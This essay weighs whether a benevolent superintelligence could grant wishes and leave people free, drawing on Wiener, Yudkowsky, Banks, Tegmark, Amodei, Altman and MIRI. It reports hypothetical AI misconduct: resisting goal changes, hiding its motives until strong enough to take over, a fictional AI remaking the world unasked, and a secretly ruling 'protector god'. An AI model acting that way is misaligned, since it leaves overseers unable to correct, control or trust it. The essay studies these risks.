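# Could a benevolent superintelligence grant people's wishes and leave them free?

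## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

A benevolent superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that is far more capable than humans and uses its abilities for people's good. Some writers hope that it could give people most of what they ask for, refuse only the dangerous requests, and otherwise leave them to live as they choose. Mathematicians were already discussing versions of this hope and its dangers in the 1940s and 1950s.

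Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Urban's popular essay *The AI Revolution* (2015) distinguishes two ways an AI could surpass us, by thinking faster or by thinking better. A mind like ours running a million times faster could do a decade's thinking in about five minutes. A chimpanzee's brain could never plan a skyscraper, however fast it ran, because it lacks the necessary abilities. Urban expects a superintelligence to be ahead of people mainly in the quality of its thinking.

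Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes "a well-educated adult" as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human thinking is not really general either. The choice of standard affects whether a system counts as AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of the well-educated adult because they combined wide knowledge with serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories.

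As of December 2026, the strongest public models can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. No publicly known system is a superintelligence in the sense above, and current alignment methods are imperfect.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit either what people want or what is good for them. Arbesman uses the word in the first sense, to mean that the AI does what we actually want and intend. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes something closer to the second, an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. The two senses differ when a smoker asks for cigarettes, which he wants but which harm him. An AI that grants wishes but refuses dangerous ones has to be aligned in both senses, and it needs some way of choosing between them when they conflict.

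### Servant, guardian, ruler

A powerful AI could play at least three roles. A servant answers requests and does nothing unasked. A guardian prevents disasters and leaves everything else to people; the purest case is a night-watchman AI, which only stops catastrophe and violence. A ruler arranges society, for instance by deciding who gets which land or what the laws should be. This last role was behind a public dispute in late 2026 over whether people should ever hand collective decisions to AI. The optimistic hope is for an AI that acts as both servant and guardian but not as ruler.

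It may be difficult to keep a superintelligent servant from becoming a ruler. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), doubted that a very capable servant would remain a servant. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example was a clever Greek slave who must often have ended up directing his less intelligent Roman master.

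A guardian can also drift into ruling. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagined a superintelligence called the Sysop that acts as a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. A person under it could do anything with the matter he owned, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky commented that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness." Yet in the same pages he has the AI offer each living person an equal share of the solar system, and he suggests a minimum endowment that anyone would have to hand over before creating a new person. Those are rules about property and reproduction, and a government that made them would be ruling. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a more modest guardian, with only mildly superhuman intelligence according to Wikipedia's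 *Friendly artificial intelligence*. Goertzel proposed it because he thought nobody yet knew enough to build a reliably friendly AI.

### The argument

Stated as an argument, the hope has six premises.

1. Ability: a superintelligence could bring about most of what people wish for. This would be false if, say, most cures required decades of trials in human bodies that no amount of cleverness could shorten.
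2. Good will: the AI would act for people's sake. This would be false if its training had taught it to win approval, so that it told people whatever pleased them.
3. Understanding: the AI could tell what people mean, and what they would ask for if they knew the relevant facts and had thought it through. This would be false if a widower asked for his wife back and nothing about him settled whether a perfect likeness would do.
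4. Compatibility: the AI could grant most people's wishes without thwarting other people's. This would be false if many of the things that people care about most were like a holy site that two religions each want to themselves.
5. Restraint: the AI would go on leaving people's time and choices to them, and nobody would turn it to other ends. This would be false if it banned one risky pastime a year until few were left.
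6. Worth: the life that people then led would be a good one. This would be false if a nurse whom nobody needed any more never found anything else that mattered to her.

If all six assumptions hold, people get most of what they ask for and stay free, at least in the sense that the AI seldom blocks their choices. Some philosophers think freedom requires more than that. Any failed assumption weakens the conclusion, but some failures are much worse than others. A benevolent AI that wasn't capable enough would disappoint people, while a capable AI could kill them if it wasn't benevolent.

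An everyday wish brings in all six. Suppose a woman asks the AI to cure her father's Parkinson's disease, which kills cells in the brain that control movement. Ability covers finding a treatment, making it and getting it to him. Good will covers why the AI helps at all, and whether it tells her if the treatment fails. Understanding matters because her request is short, and a drug that stopped his tremor but made him a compulsive gambler would satisfy its wording. Her father also didn't make the request, and he may have his own views about what happens to his brain.

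The compatibility premise matters once there is a second patient. If the treatment uses something scarce, curing this man makes somebody else wait. Even an unlimited supply might not remove the conflict. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener recalled a dinner at which doctors talked of abolishing old age. The idea terrified him, because he thought humanity could not long survive if everyone lived indefinitely. He was assuming fixed resources, and a superintelligence might enlarge them. A strong version of the ability premise would therefore cover part of what the compatibility premise assumes, but not all of it, because no increase in resources lets two people hold the same office.

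Then the father recovers and buys a motorcycle. The AI that repaired his brain could easily stop him from riding, and could give good medical reasons for doing so. Restraint is the premise that the AI doesn't stop him. Worth concerns both his twenty extra years and the local neurologist, who has no patients left.

### Which wishes are safe?

A safe wish is a request the AI can fulfil without serious harm to others, without irreversible harm the asker would regret, and without giving anyone power over everyone else. A request for a new plague fails the first condition, and a request for a speech no voter could resist may well fail the third.

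The second condition is harder to apply, because it concerns harm to the person asking. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another early paper (Yudkowsky, 2004), discusses a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A does what he said but does not help him. So far the example supports granting the wishes people would have if they were informed, but Yudkowsky then asks what happens if Fred hears the explanation and still disagrees. Between human friends, he thinks, Fred should get to decide, since people are bad at guessing what others really want and too fond of running other people's lives. He judges a genie differently. If it explained to Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred insisted, Yudkowsky could see little moral difference between that and shooting him.

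Somebody has to decide what counts as serious and what Fred would regret. If Fred decides, the second condition protects him only when he already agrees with it. If the AI decides, people are only as free as its judgement allows. If a company or a government writes the list of refusals, its officials hold some of the power over everyone else that the third condition forbids. Even the Sysop's short list would be hard to enforce without knowing what runs on home computers, since Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to stop people from creating a mind on one in order to torment it. The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's work, and an early reply, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. The objection has force here because what counts as "safe" is partly a political question. An AI that predicted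 every consequence of a wish would still need somebody's standard for which consequences are too bad.

### Where the idea comes from

Stories about wishes that go wrong are ancient. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* cites Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, and the golem of Prague, which protected its community without pause until people had to stop it. Wiener applied such stories to computers. His favourite was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a father wishes on a magic paw for £200. His son dies in an accident at the factory, and the company sends the parents £200. They wish for their son to come back, a ghost knocks at the door, and the father uses the last wish to send it away.

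Wiener (1949) used the genie story in *The Machine Age*, an essay that *The New York Times* commissioned but never ran. In the excerpts that Markoff published there in 2013, Wiener's main point is that machines will do what we ask, which may not be what we should have asked for. He also saw no reason to expect the genie to be well disposed towards us, so he doubted both the good will premise and the understanding premise.

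In later versions, Wiener adds that people usually get what they want by making corrections as they go, comparing each step with what they hoped for and turning back if it looks wrong. They can't do this with a fast machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory, set for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before anyone thinks to stop it. In the 1964 book he said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He did not expect a "comfortable hammock" in which people could lie while robots waited on them, because stating their purposes well enough would be harder work than ever.

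Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener that "a machine is not a genie". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his reply at more length. Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that somebody has not put in. Wiener's 1960 article had already described checkers programs that could beat the person who programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training, which is hard to reconcile with Samuel's view. Machines that now prove theorems their makers could not prove are even harder to reconcile with it.

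Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would at some stage take control. The British statistician I. J. Good described how they might get far enough ahead to do so. A machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected that people would then have no need to work, and that either utopia or extermination would follow, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper's most famous sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention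 people will ever have to make, but only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the sentence often drop this condition. Without it, the sentence covers only the machine's ability, which Good plainly saw was not enough. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, kept the condition.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* set out to describe a machine that would want to be benevolent, since he thought no one could count on restraining it by force. In one short summary, he described its task as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", where the word "involuntary" leaves people free to refuse the improvement. He was also relaxed about giving an AI power. He argued that humans abuse power because they evolved to, and that an AI need not share this tendency, although he said his whole verdict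 depended on this being true. By 2004 he was stressing how hard the engineering would be, since a machine trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building. He has a device that makes whatever outcome he specifies more likely. The device has a regret button, but it also works to keep him from pressing it. A burning beam flattens him before he can reach the button, and the device counts this as a success. Many readers concluded that a superintelligence would misunderstand us. Yudkowsky corrected them in a note of May 2024, explaining that the essay is about how much one would have to get an AI to *want* and doesn't claim that an AI couldn't work out what people mean. The correction matters more now that chatbots interpret loosely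 worded requests quite well, because this skill is much stronger evidence that a superintelligence would understand us than that it would have good will toward us.

### Possible, likely, desirable

Writers on this subject easily confuse three claims. The first is that the future described here is possible, which means only that nothing rules it out. Good claimed roughly this much in 1959, when he named both utopia and extermination as possible outcomes and did not say which to expect.

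Calling this outcome likely means claiming that all six premises will probably hold together, which takes more than finding each of them plausible. If each had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. The chances are not independent, though. An AI with real good will would presumably work at understanding people, which raises the joint probability, while great ability makes any failure of restraint more dangerous. The likelihood also depends on how we get there. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, finds that they tend to describe the eventual future and skip the period in which AI is advancing quickly and who will hold power is unsettled. Such a proposal can show that a good future is possible, but it gives little reason to expect one.

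Whether the future is desirable is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on the premise of worth. According to the same survey, people agree more readily about what would be a disaster than about what would be a good life. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth in mind and character, but he knew that other people thought pain and death served a purpose. Someone who thinks so could accept the first five premises, expect the Sysop to arrive when predicted, and still wish that nobody would build it.

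## What futures do the optimists describe?

The most detailed picture of life among benevolent superintelligences comes from fiction. Between 1987 and 2012 the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published nine novels and some stories about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people in the care of AIs called Minds. The physicist Max Tegmark later sketched a dozen futures in a popular book, and the heads of two leading AI companies have written essays about the futures they hope for. These writers had different aims, so it is easier to compare their futures by asking the same four questions about each: who decides, which wishes the AI refuses, how people spend the day, and whether they can leave.

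### The Culture

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) described a society without material scarcity. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, so nobody exploits humans or AIs. People live for 350 to 400 years, mostly in the body of someone in their mid-twenties. They can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release drugs from their own glands at will. Banks admitted that this was partly wish-fulfilment but saw no shame in it, because he considered fulfilling wishes one of civilisation's highest functions.

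Officially, any citizen of the Culture may call a ballot on anything at any time, and everyone the result would affect, machines included, has one vote. An AI then carries out the decision, and the humans involved take turns as liaison officers. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, however, the Minds govern the worlds that people live in. Both descriptions can be true, because the voters decide what should happen and the Minds control everything needed to make it happen. On a starship, even the vote is only a courtesy. Banks wrote that the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, and he ranked humans aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites." The people of the Culture therefore have non-interference, meaning that nobody actually blocks their choices, but not non-domination,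 which would require that nobody had unchecked power to block them.

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and the usual penalty for bad manners is being invited to fewer parties. The Culture offers murderers treatment and assigns each of them a slap-drone, a robot that follows them for the rest of their lives to make sure they never kill again. Would-be tyrants mostly occupy themselves with elaborate games. If one takes a starship to a less advanced planet to rule as a god, he is stopped by Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. These refusals are close to what the definition of a safe wish would require, because they rule out violence and conquest but leave people free to harm themselves. Most citizens let themselves die after about four centuries, though they can choose to be immortal or to sleep until something interesting happens.

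Work in the Culture is a form of play. Banks saw a danger in this, because people "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless." One of his remedies is light, interesting work supervising the machinery, which the Culture can expand or reduce to match the number of people who want it. This might not comfort someone who knew that the factory would run just as well without her. His other remedy is Contact, whose good works among less fortunate civilisations let everyone else feel useful at second hand. So the contentment of people in the Culture depends partly on people outside it being worse off. Contact also interferes in other societies without their permission. Banks told Strange Horizons that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that it was generally doing the right thing.

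People can leave the Culture, alone or in huge numbers. When the ships and habitats voted on whether to go to war with the Idirans, the losing side declared itself neutral, and much of it never rejoined. Anyone who renounces the Culture loses its technology, and Contact makes sure they don't enter their new society with too great an advantage over the locals.

Banks only sketched why the Minds are kind. He accepted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us, but thought it "quite possible" that they would agree to help, especially if their designers intended that. He also expected any intelligent machine to find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself, which assumes that an AI would find the same things boring as he did.

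### Tegmark's scenarios

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI, including several in which humans die out. In four of the others, people are supposed to live well.

Tegmark's benevolent dictator is a superintelligence that openly runs the world under strict rules, and most people are glad that it does. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including ones for learning, art, pleasure and religion. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and anyone who dislikes them can move quickly to another sector at any time. The philosopher Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, in which people found communities and leave them as they please, is similar but has no dictator. People in Tegmark's scenario are comfortable, but they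 are under constant surveillance and many feel that their lives lack purpose. The AI has already made the discoveries that a scientist would have hoped to make, and nobody can change how society is run.

The protector god avoids this complaint by hiding. This AI is almost all-knowing and all-powerful, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own fate, and many of them doubt that it exists. To stay hidden, it allows suffering it could prevent, since curing every sick child would soon reveal its existence. People's sense of control also depends on not knowing who is really in control. The scheme is an odd way to grant wishes, because nobody can ask the AI for anything or tell it to stop.

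In the libertarian utopia, nobody is in charge. Humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and uploads (human minds running on computers) live in peace because they respect each other's property. The machines have zones to themselves, and people who owned land when the machine economy took off have grown rich by selling a little of it. But owners can do terrible things on their own property, including to conscious programs. Tegmark also doubted that the arrangement would last, since superintelligences that gained nothing from humans might stop respecting people's property rights.

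The egalitarian utopia abolishes property and pays everyone an income. Designs are free to copy, and robots make whatever people want from them. It has no superintelligence, and Tegmark thought this made it unstable, because somebody might eventually build one. Another of his scenarios, the gatekeeper, has a superintelligence whose only task is to prevent a second one. That task is narrower than even a night-watchman AI's, but it still has a large drawback, because the gatekeeper has to hold back technology permanently.

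### Forecasts from the AI companies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, kept to the first five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives because he wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, and in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines it arriving in about 2027. AI systems have already proved unsolved theorems, one of the abilities on his 2024 list.

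Amodei's best-known prediction is that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. This tenfold speed-up is small compared with the amount of thinking he assumes will be available. A million copies of an AI, each working at ten times human speed, would do the mental work of ten million people. He expects much of this capacity to go unused, because later experiments have to wait for earlier ones and biological processes are slow. Human cells in a dish, for instance, need about a day to divide. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

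He has several reasons for expecting as much as a tenfold gain. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for a large share of progress in biology because they make so many others possible. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they had to. Biologists had seen CRISPR sequences in bacteria by the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use them to edit genes. Even clinical trials are slow partly because drugs are weak, since it takes a long trial with many patients to detect a small benefit.

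If this is right, the ability premise becomes much more believable for wishes like the cure for Parkinson's disease. The repeated successes are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a scientist who has made one great discovery also gets the money, students and equipment to make the next. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* calls the vision inspiring and then questions it. One of the boldest forecasts in Amodei's essay is that people might live to about 150. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that gain came from fewer people dying young, so it is weak evidence that anyone can reach 150.

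Amodei is less confident about politics. He thinks AI could strengthen democratic institutions, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by default, as he expects it to favour health. He would like a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that join them. Elected governments would then have the final say. He expects people to work alongside AI for some time and then to need a new economic system, which he doesn't try to design. He isn't very worried about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from other people and not from being the best at something. Some people will presumably refuse the new medicine, and he would try to persuade them without forcing them.

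In June 2025 Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a shorter and calmer essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He began by claiming that the takeoff has already begun and feels surprisingly ordinary, because people soon take each new marvel for granted. He predicted that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026, as they have, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant, and people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he trusted people to find new ones, and remarked that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake.

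Altman's plan has two steps. The first is to solve alignment, by which he means getting AI to act on what people collectively want in the long run. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Users would have a great deal of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on." Altman urges the world to start discussing these bounds soon but doesn't propose any, which leaves open the difficult question of which wishes are safe to grant.

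| Future | Who decides? | Which wishes does it refuse? | How do people spend the day? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks's Culture | Everyone votes, and the Minds carry out the result | Murder, violence, conquest | Play, hobbies, travel, some good works | Yes, but without the technology |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | The AI | Harm, weapons, a rival AI, and anything the local sector bans | In whichever sector suits them | They can change sector, but not ruler |
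| Tegmark's protector god | The AI, in secret | It takes no requests | Much as now, with fewer disasters | No, and few know there is anything to leave |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Owners, on their own property | Violations of property | As their wealth allows | They can move between zones |
| Tegmark's egalitarian utopia | People, without a superintelligence | Unclear | As they like, on a guaranteed income | Unclear |
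| Amodei's essay | Elected governments, if democracies keep the lead | Unclear | With friends and family, on projects, at some work | They can decline the medicine |
| Altman's essay | Society sets limits, and users choose within them | Unclear | Much as now, in new jobs | Some can decline to "plug in" to machines |

The two executives describe the first years after powerful AI arrives, and Banks describes a society nine thousand years old, so their futures could be stages of one history. Amodei ends his essay with Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture beats the emperor of a brutal state at the game that state uses to choose its rulers. Amodei thinks this illustrates how fairness and cooperation can win even in a hostile setting. The story illustrates that hope well, but it isn't evidence for it, because Banks chose the outcome.

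### A machine that grants almost any wish

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, people receive nearly the same gifts as Banks's characters but are miserable. The novel's AI, Prime Intellect, must follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids it to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction, the second requires it to obey human orders that don't conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself when doing so doesn't conflict with the other two.

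Prime Intellect finds a way to manipulate matter directly and soon cures every disease. Then it replaces the physical universe with one that it can run more efficiently, where people can have almost anything they ask for, but not death. Caroline, whom the machine saved when she was 106 and dying of cancer, becomes famous for arranging her own gruesome killings, and it revives her every time. Eventually she finds Lawrence, the programmer who built it. The two of them convince Prime Intellect that it has harmed the people it was protecting, the contradiction destroys it, and they wake up with nothing in a wilderness.

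Ability is the only premise that plainly holds in the novel, where the machine is powerful enough to remake the world before anyone can object. Its good will is limited. Prime Intellect protects people because its rules require it to, and those rules treat death as a harm even to someone who wants to die. It follows requests accurately but fails at understanding, because it cannot give weight to Caroline's long-considered view of her own life. Compatibility seems to hold, since everyone can have a private world, but people no longer need anything from each other.

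Prime Intellect's world fails worst on restraint, because nobody asked for the new universe and nobody can refuse it. It also fails on worth. Caroline despairs because effort and loss mean nothing when a machine can undo them, so she seeks the only dangers it allows her. The rule that traps her resembles the ban on irreversible harm in the definition of a safe wish, except that Prime Intellect never asks whether she would regret anything.

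Williams chose an unusual heroine, and a novel can't show how most people would feel. Still, Banks's characters are mostly contented. They have as much comfort as she does and almost as much safety, but unlike her, they can die and they can leave. Those freedoms may matter more to whether life seems worth living than how many wishes the AI grants. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses at length what people would do if nothing needed doing.

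### Two attempts to order the field

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts hopeful proposals into five rough clusters. Its author thinks a single future could combine them.

- Abundance: AI makes everyone so much richer that fighting over shares isn't worth the risk, and AI agents make it cheap to strike and enforce deals. This works only if people care more about what they have than about having more than others, and if defence is easier than attack.
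- Liberal pluralism: nobody, including a superintelligence that is sure of its values, may impose a utopia on anyone else. The right to leave is what enforces this.
- Waypoints: people don't yet know enough to choose a permanent future, so they should aim for a position from which they could still reach many good ones.
- Cosmic bargains: humans accept a limited part of the universe and AIs take the rest. Humans would need some leverage to get even that, or AIs with reasons of their own to offer it.
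- Preference extrapolation: AI works out what people would want on reflection, either for humanity as a whole, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, or person by person with bargaining between the results.

The Culture combines the first two. Tegmark's dictator offers the variety of the second without its ban on rulers. According to the mapping, most talk of good futures by the heads of AI companies stops at cured diseases, cheap energy and general prosperity, which nearly every proposal takes for granted. The mapping argues that such a world probably wouldn't last long, because somebody would push further. Even if it did last, the things people value for the status they confer would remain scarce, and the questions about power would still be open. This criticism is fair to Altman's essay but less fair to Amodei, who devotes two of his five topics to governance and meaning, though he is more tentative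 about them than about biology.

The mapping also shows a problem with the last column of the table. People have a real right to leave any community only if an enforcer is strong enough to stop every community from trapping its members. Nobody can leave that enforcer's reach. The mapping's author thinks this is probably not fatal, since classical liberals give the same job to the state. But people today can sometimes move to another state, and no state is vastly more intelligent than all its citizens combined. In Tegmark's divided Earth, the enforcer is the dictator. In the Culture, it is the Minds and Contact, who watch even people who have left.

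Which cluster somebody prefers often depends on what they fear. Someone who most fears a lone terrorist with an engineered virus will accept more concentrated power than someone who most fears a permanent tyranny. The author also separates proposals that name a destination, such as a cosmic bargain, from those that describe conditions under which people could find a good destination for themselves.

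In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) leans towards a future in which AGI helps to establish the conditions for human flourishing. He argues that averting apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people must first decide which transformations they want. He calls for a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope" and draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century. Cave is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. His essay appeared with the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started, but it represents his own views, not Google's.

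That century gives at least two reasons for humility. First, the planners of a perfect society can be wrong about what is good. Forethought, a research organisation that has published on the waypoint idea under the name "viatopia", notes that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards look quite dystopian to modern readers. It expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. Second, planners can stop listening. Banks thought a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better, but he said real planned economies had always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals.

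A superintelligence might be far better than a Soviet ministry at forecasting how many shoes people need. But it wouldn't automatically give them a say in what the economy was for, and it might discourage them from seeking one, because few people bother to amend a plan that seems better than anything they could suggest. By this standard, the benevolent dictator does badly even if all its decisions are good. Altman's unspecified bounds do better because they leave the decision to society, but humility also requires a way to correct mistakes, and he doesn't describe one.

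### What stays vague

Most of these optimists say little about which wishes a superintelligence would refuse. Banks and Tegmark name some forbidden acts, nearly all of which almost everybody condemns. Neither discusses at length a request that reasonable people disagree about, such as a parent's wish to make a child more obedient. Amodei and Altman don't try to list forbidden acts.

Another gap is population growth, since abundance lasts only if the number of people doesn't outgrow it. A mind that runs on a computer could copy itself in an afternoon. The Culture relies on a convention that each person gives birth to one child. That may be enough where people care what their neighbours think, but a single group that ignored the convention could eventually outnumber everyone else. A law like the Sysop's endowment rule would be harder to ignore.

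The largest gap in these accounts is how we would reach the futures they describe. The mapping's author worries about a "last scramble" for position, in which people fight over who will control the enormous wealth they expect soon. Amodei has a plan for this period, but it requires his coalition to win the scramble. Altman proposes solving alignment first and then sharing out the results, but he doesn't explain who would hold the technology in between or why they would give it up.

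Banks argued that states and companies would lose their power once people lived in self-sufficient ships and habitats, since a rebel habitat is hard to besiege and destroying it gains the attacker nothing. The forces of repression would have to win every time, because a single rebel victory would be enough. This depends on people moving into space before anyone has an AI that can watch them all, and the AI now looks likely to come first. Banks called the moment of breaking away the most vulnerable point in the Culture's history, and he never told that story in full. He also suspected that the Culture needed a more rational species than ours.

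## Why expect a good outcome?

Optimists expect a good outcome for two main reasons. Looking after people would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, and an AI that roughly meant well would help fix its own faults. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a different argument, that people alive today have reason to try for such a future even if the odds are poor.

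### Kindness may be cheap

The world economy produces roughly $110 trillion a year. If AI made it a thousand times larger, paying eight billion people $100,000 a year each would take about 0.7% of the total. Whoever or whatever controlled that economy would need to care about people only slightly to keep them all in comfort, which makes the good will premise look much easier to satisfy.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that sparing us would take an even smaller share of an AI's resources. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that share of its energy. Yudkowsky did the calculation to attack the argument that an AI would spare us because it would lose so little. A small loss matters only if the AI wants to spare us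 at all. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who will not give you $77 even though it is the same share of his $170 billion.

Rich people spend some of their money on protecting endangered species, and a similar share of an AI's resources would be plenty for us. But sparing us may hold an AI back most at the start, when it is in a hurry and has only one planet to work with. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that living things contain a lot of energy, which an indifferent AI could use. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* warns that waste heat from fast-growing industry could make Earth uninhabitable within months.

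In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov accepts much of the argument that providing for humans would take few resources, but draws a gloomier conclusion from it. Nesov suggests that AIs trained on human writing may come to care about us as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. These AIs would not need human labour, so they would have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. Their only scarce resource would be matter, and once they had set some aside for humans, they could manage that share about as well as physics allows.

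But humanity's share might be a tiny fraction of the four billion galaxies that Nesov thinks are within reach. No human, however enhanced, could then grow to match the AIs in charge, because the size of a mind depends on the matter available to it. In the very distant future, humanity's share would also limit how long people and their civilisations could last.

Most everyday wishes could still be granted in this outcome. The man with Parkinson's disease would get his cure, and his daughter might never think about who controls the galaxies. But anyone who wanted humans to decide what becomes of the universe would not get that wish, and everyone would depend on the AIs' slight preference for keeping people alive. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called this balance very fragile, because people would die out if the AIs valued them a little less and would share real power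 if the AIs valued them a little more. Another comment describes an AI that gives people as little as possible. It could keep genetic data and an archive of the internet, then recreate humanity when convenient. This would take fewer resources than any other kindness, but everyone now alive would be dead.

### Could a decent AI correct itself?

People wouldn't need to build a perfect AI if a decent one would help to improve itself. An AI that cared about what people meant would want to hear about its mistakes. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the first AGI-level system exists, because safety researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing at its design, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Nesov adds that the first AGIs might oppose building anything smarter until somebody knew how to do it safely, since a badly made superintelligence would threaten them too.

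Self-correction works better for some faults than others. If a widower asks for his wife back and the AI isn't sure what he means, it can ask him. A fault in the AI's goals is much harder to correct. MIRI argues that an AI pursuing one goal will usually achieve less of it if people give it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. For instance, an AI that wanted approval would gain nothing by reporting that it wanted approval. Self-correction is therefore most believable as support for the premise that the AI understands what people want, and it largely assumes the premise that the AI has good will.

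MIRI further objects that engineers usually learn from failure, but AI developers may not get the chance. They now improve AI models by trial and error, but some problems may appear only when an AI is powerful enough to take over, and the first serious mistake at that point could kill everyone who might have learned from it. Testing weaker systems may not help, just as you can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. MIRI also rejects the plan of using unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence.

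Commenters on *The Problem* argued about how suddenly this moment would arrive. One critic thought that AIs of roughly human ability might exist for three years before vastly superhuman ones, giving people time to study the weaker AIs and use them for safety work. The critic thought this would make a takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay answered with a story about a city raising a dragon. Whatever the citizens learn from the harmless hatchling has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. If 24 things change as the dragon grows, and its keepers see early signs of 12 and foresee 6 more, they will still be unprepared for the other 6.

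The critic replied that two situations can differ without differing in any way that matters. A machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The dragon story shows that people would have to take one step they could not fully test, as many of MIRI's critics already grant, but it doesn't show that the step will probably fail. Whether it fails depends a lot on whether the AI is hiding anything. An AI that behaves well only because it is weak would pass every test until it was strong, while a sincere AI with ordinary faults would probably keep admitting to them. Self-correction is a good reason for hope if the AI starts out honest, but it isn't evidence that the AI will start out that way.

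### What people now alive stand to gain

Opponents of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because people who refuse superintelligence will keep dying, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

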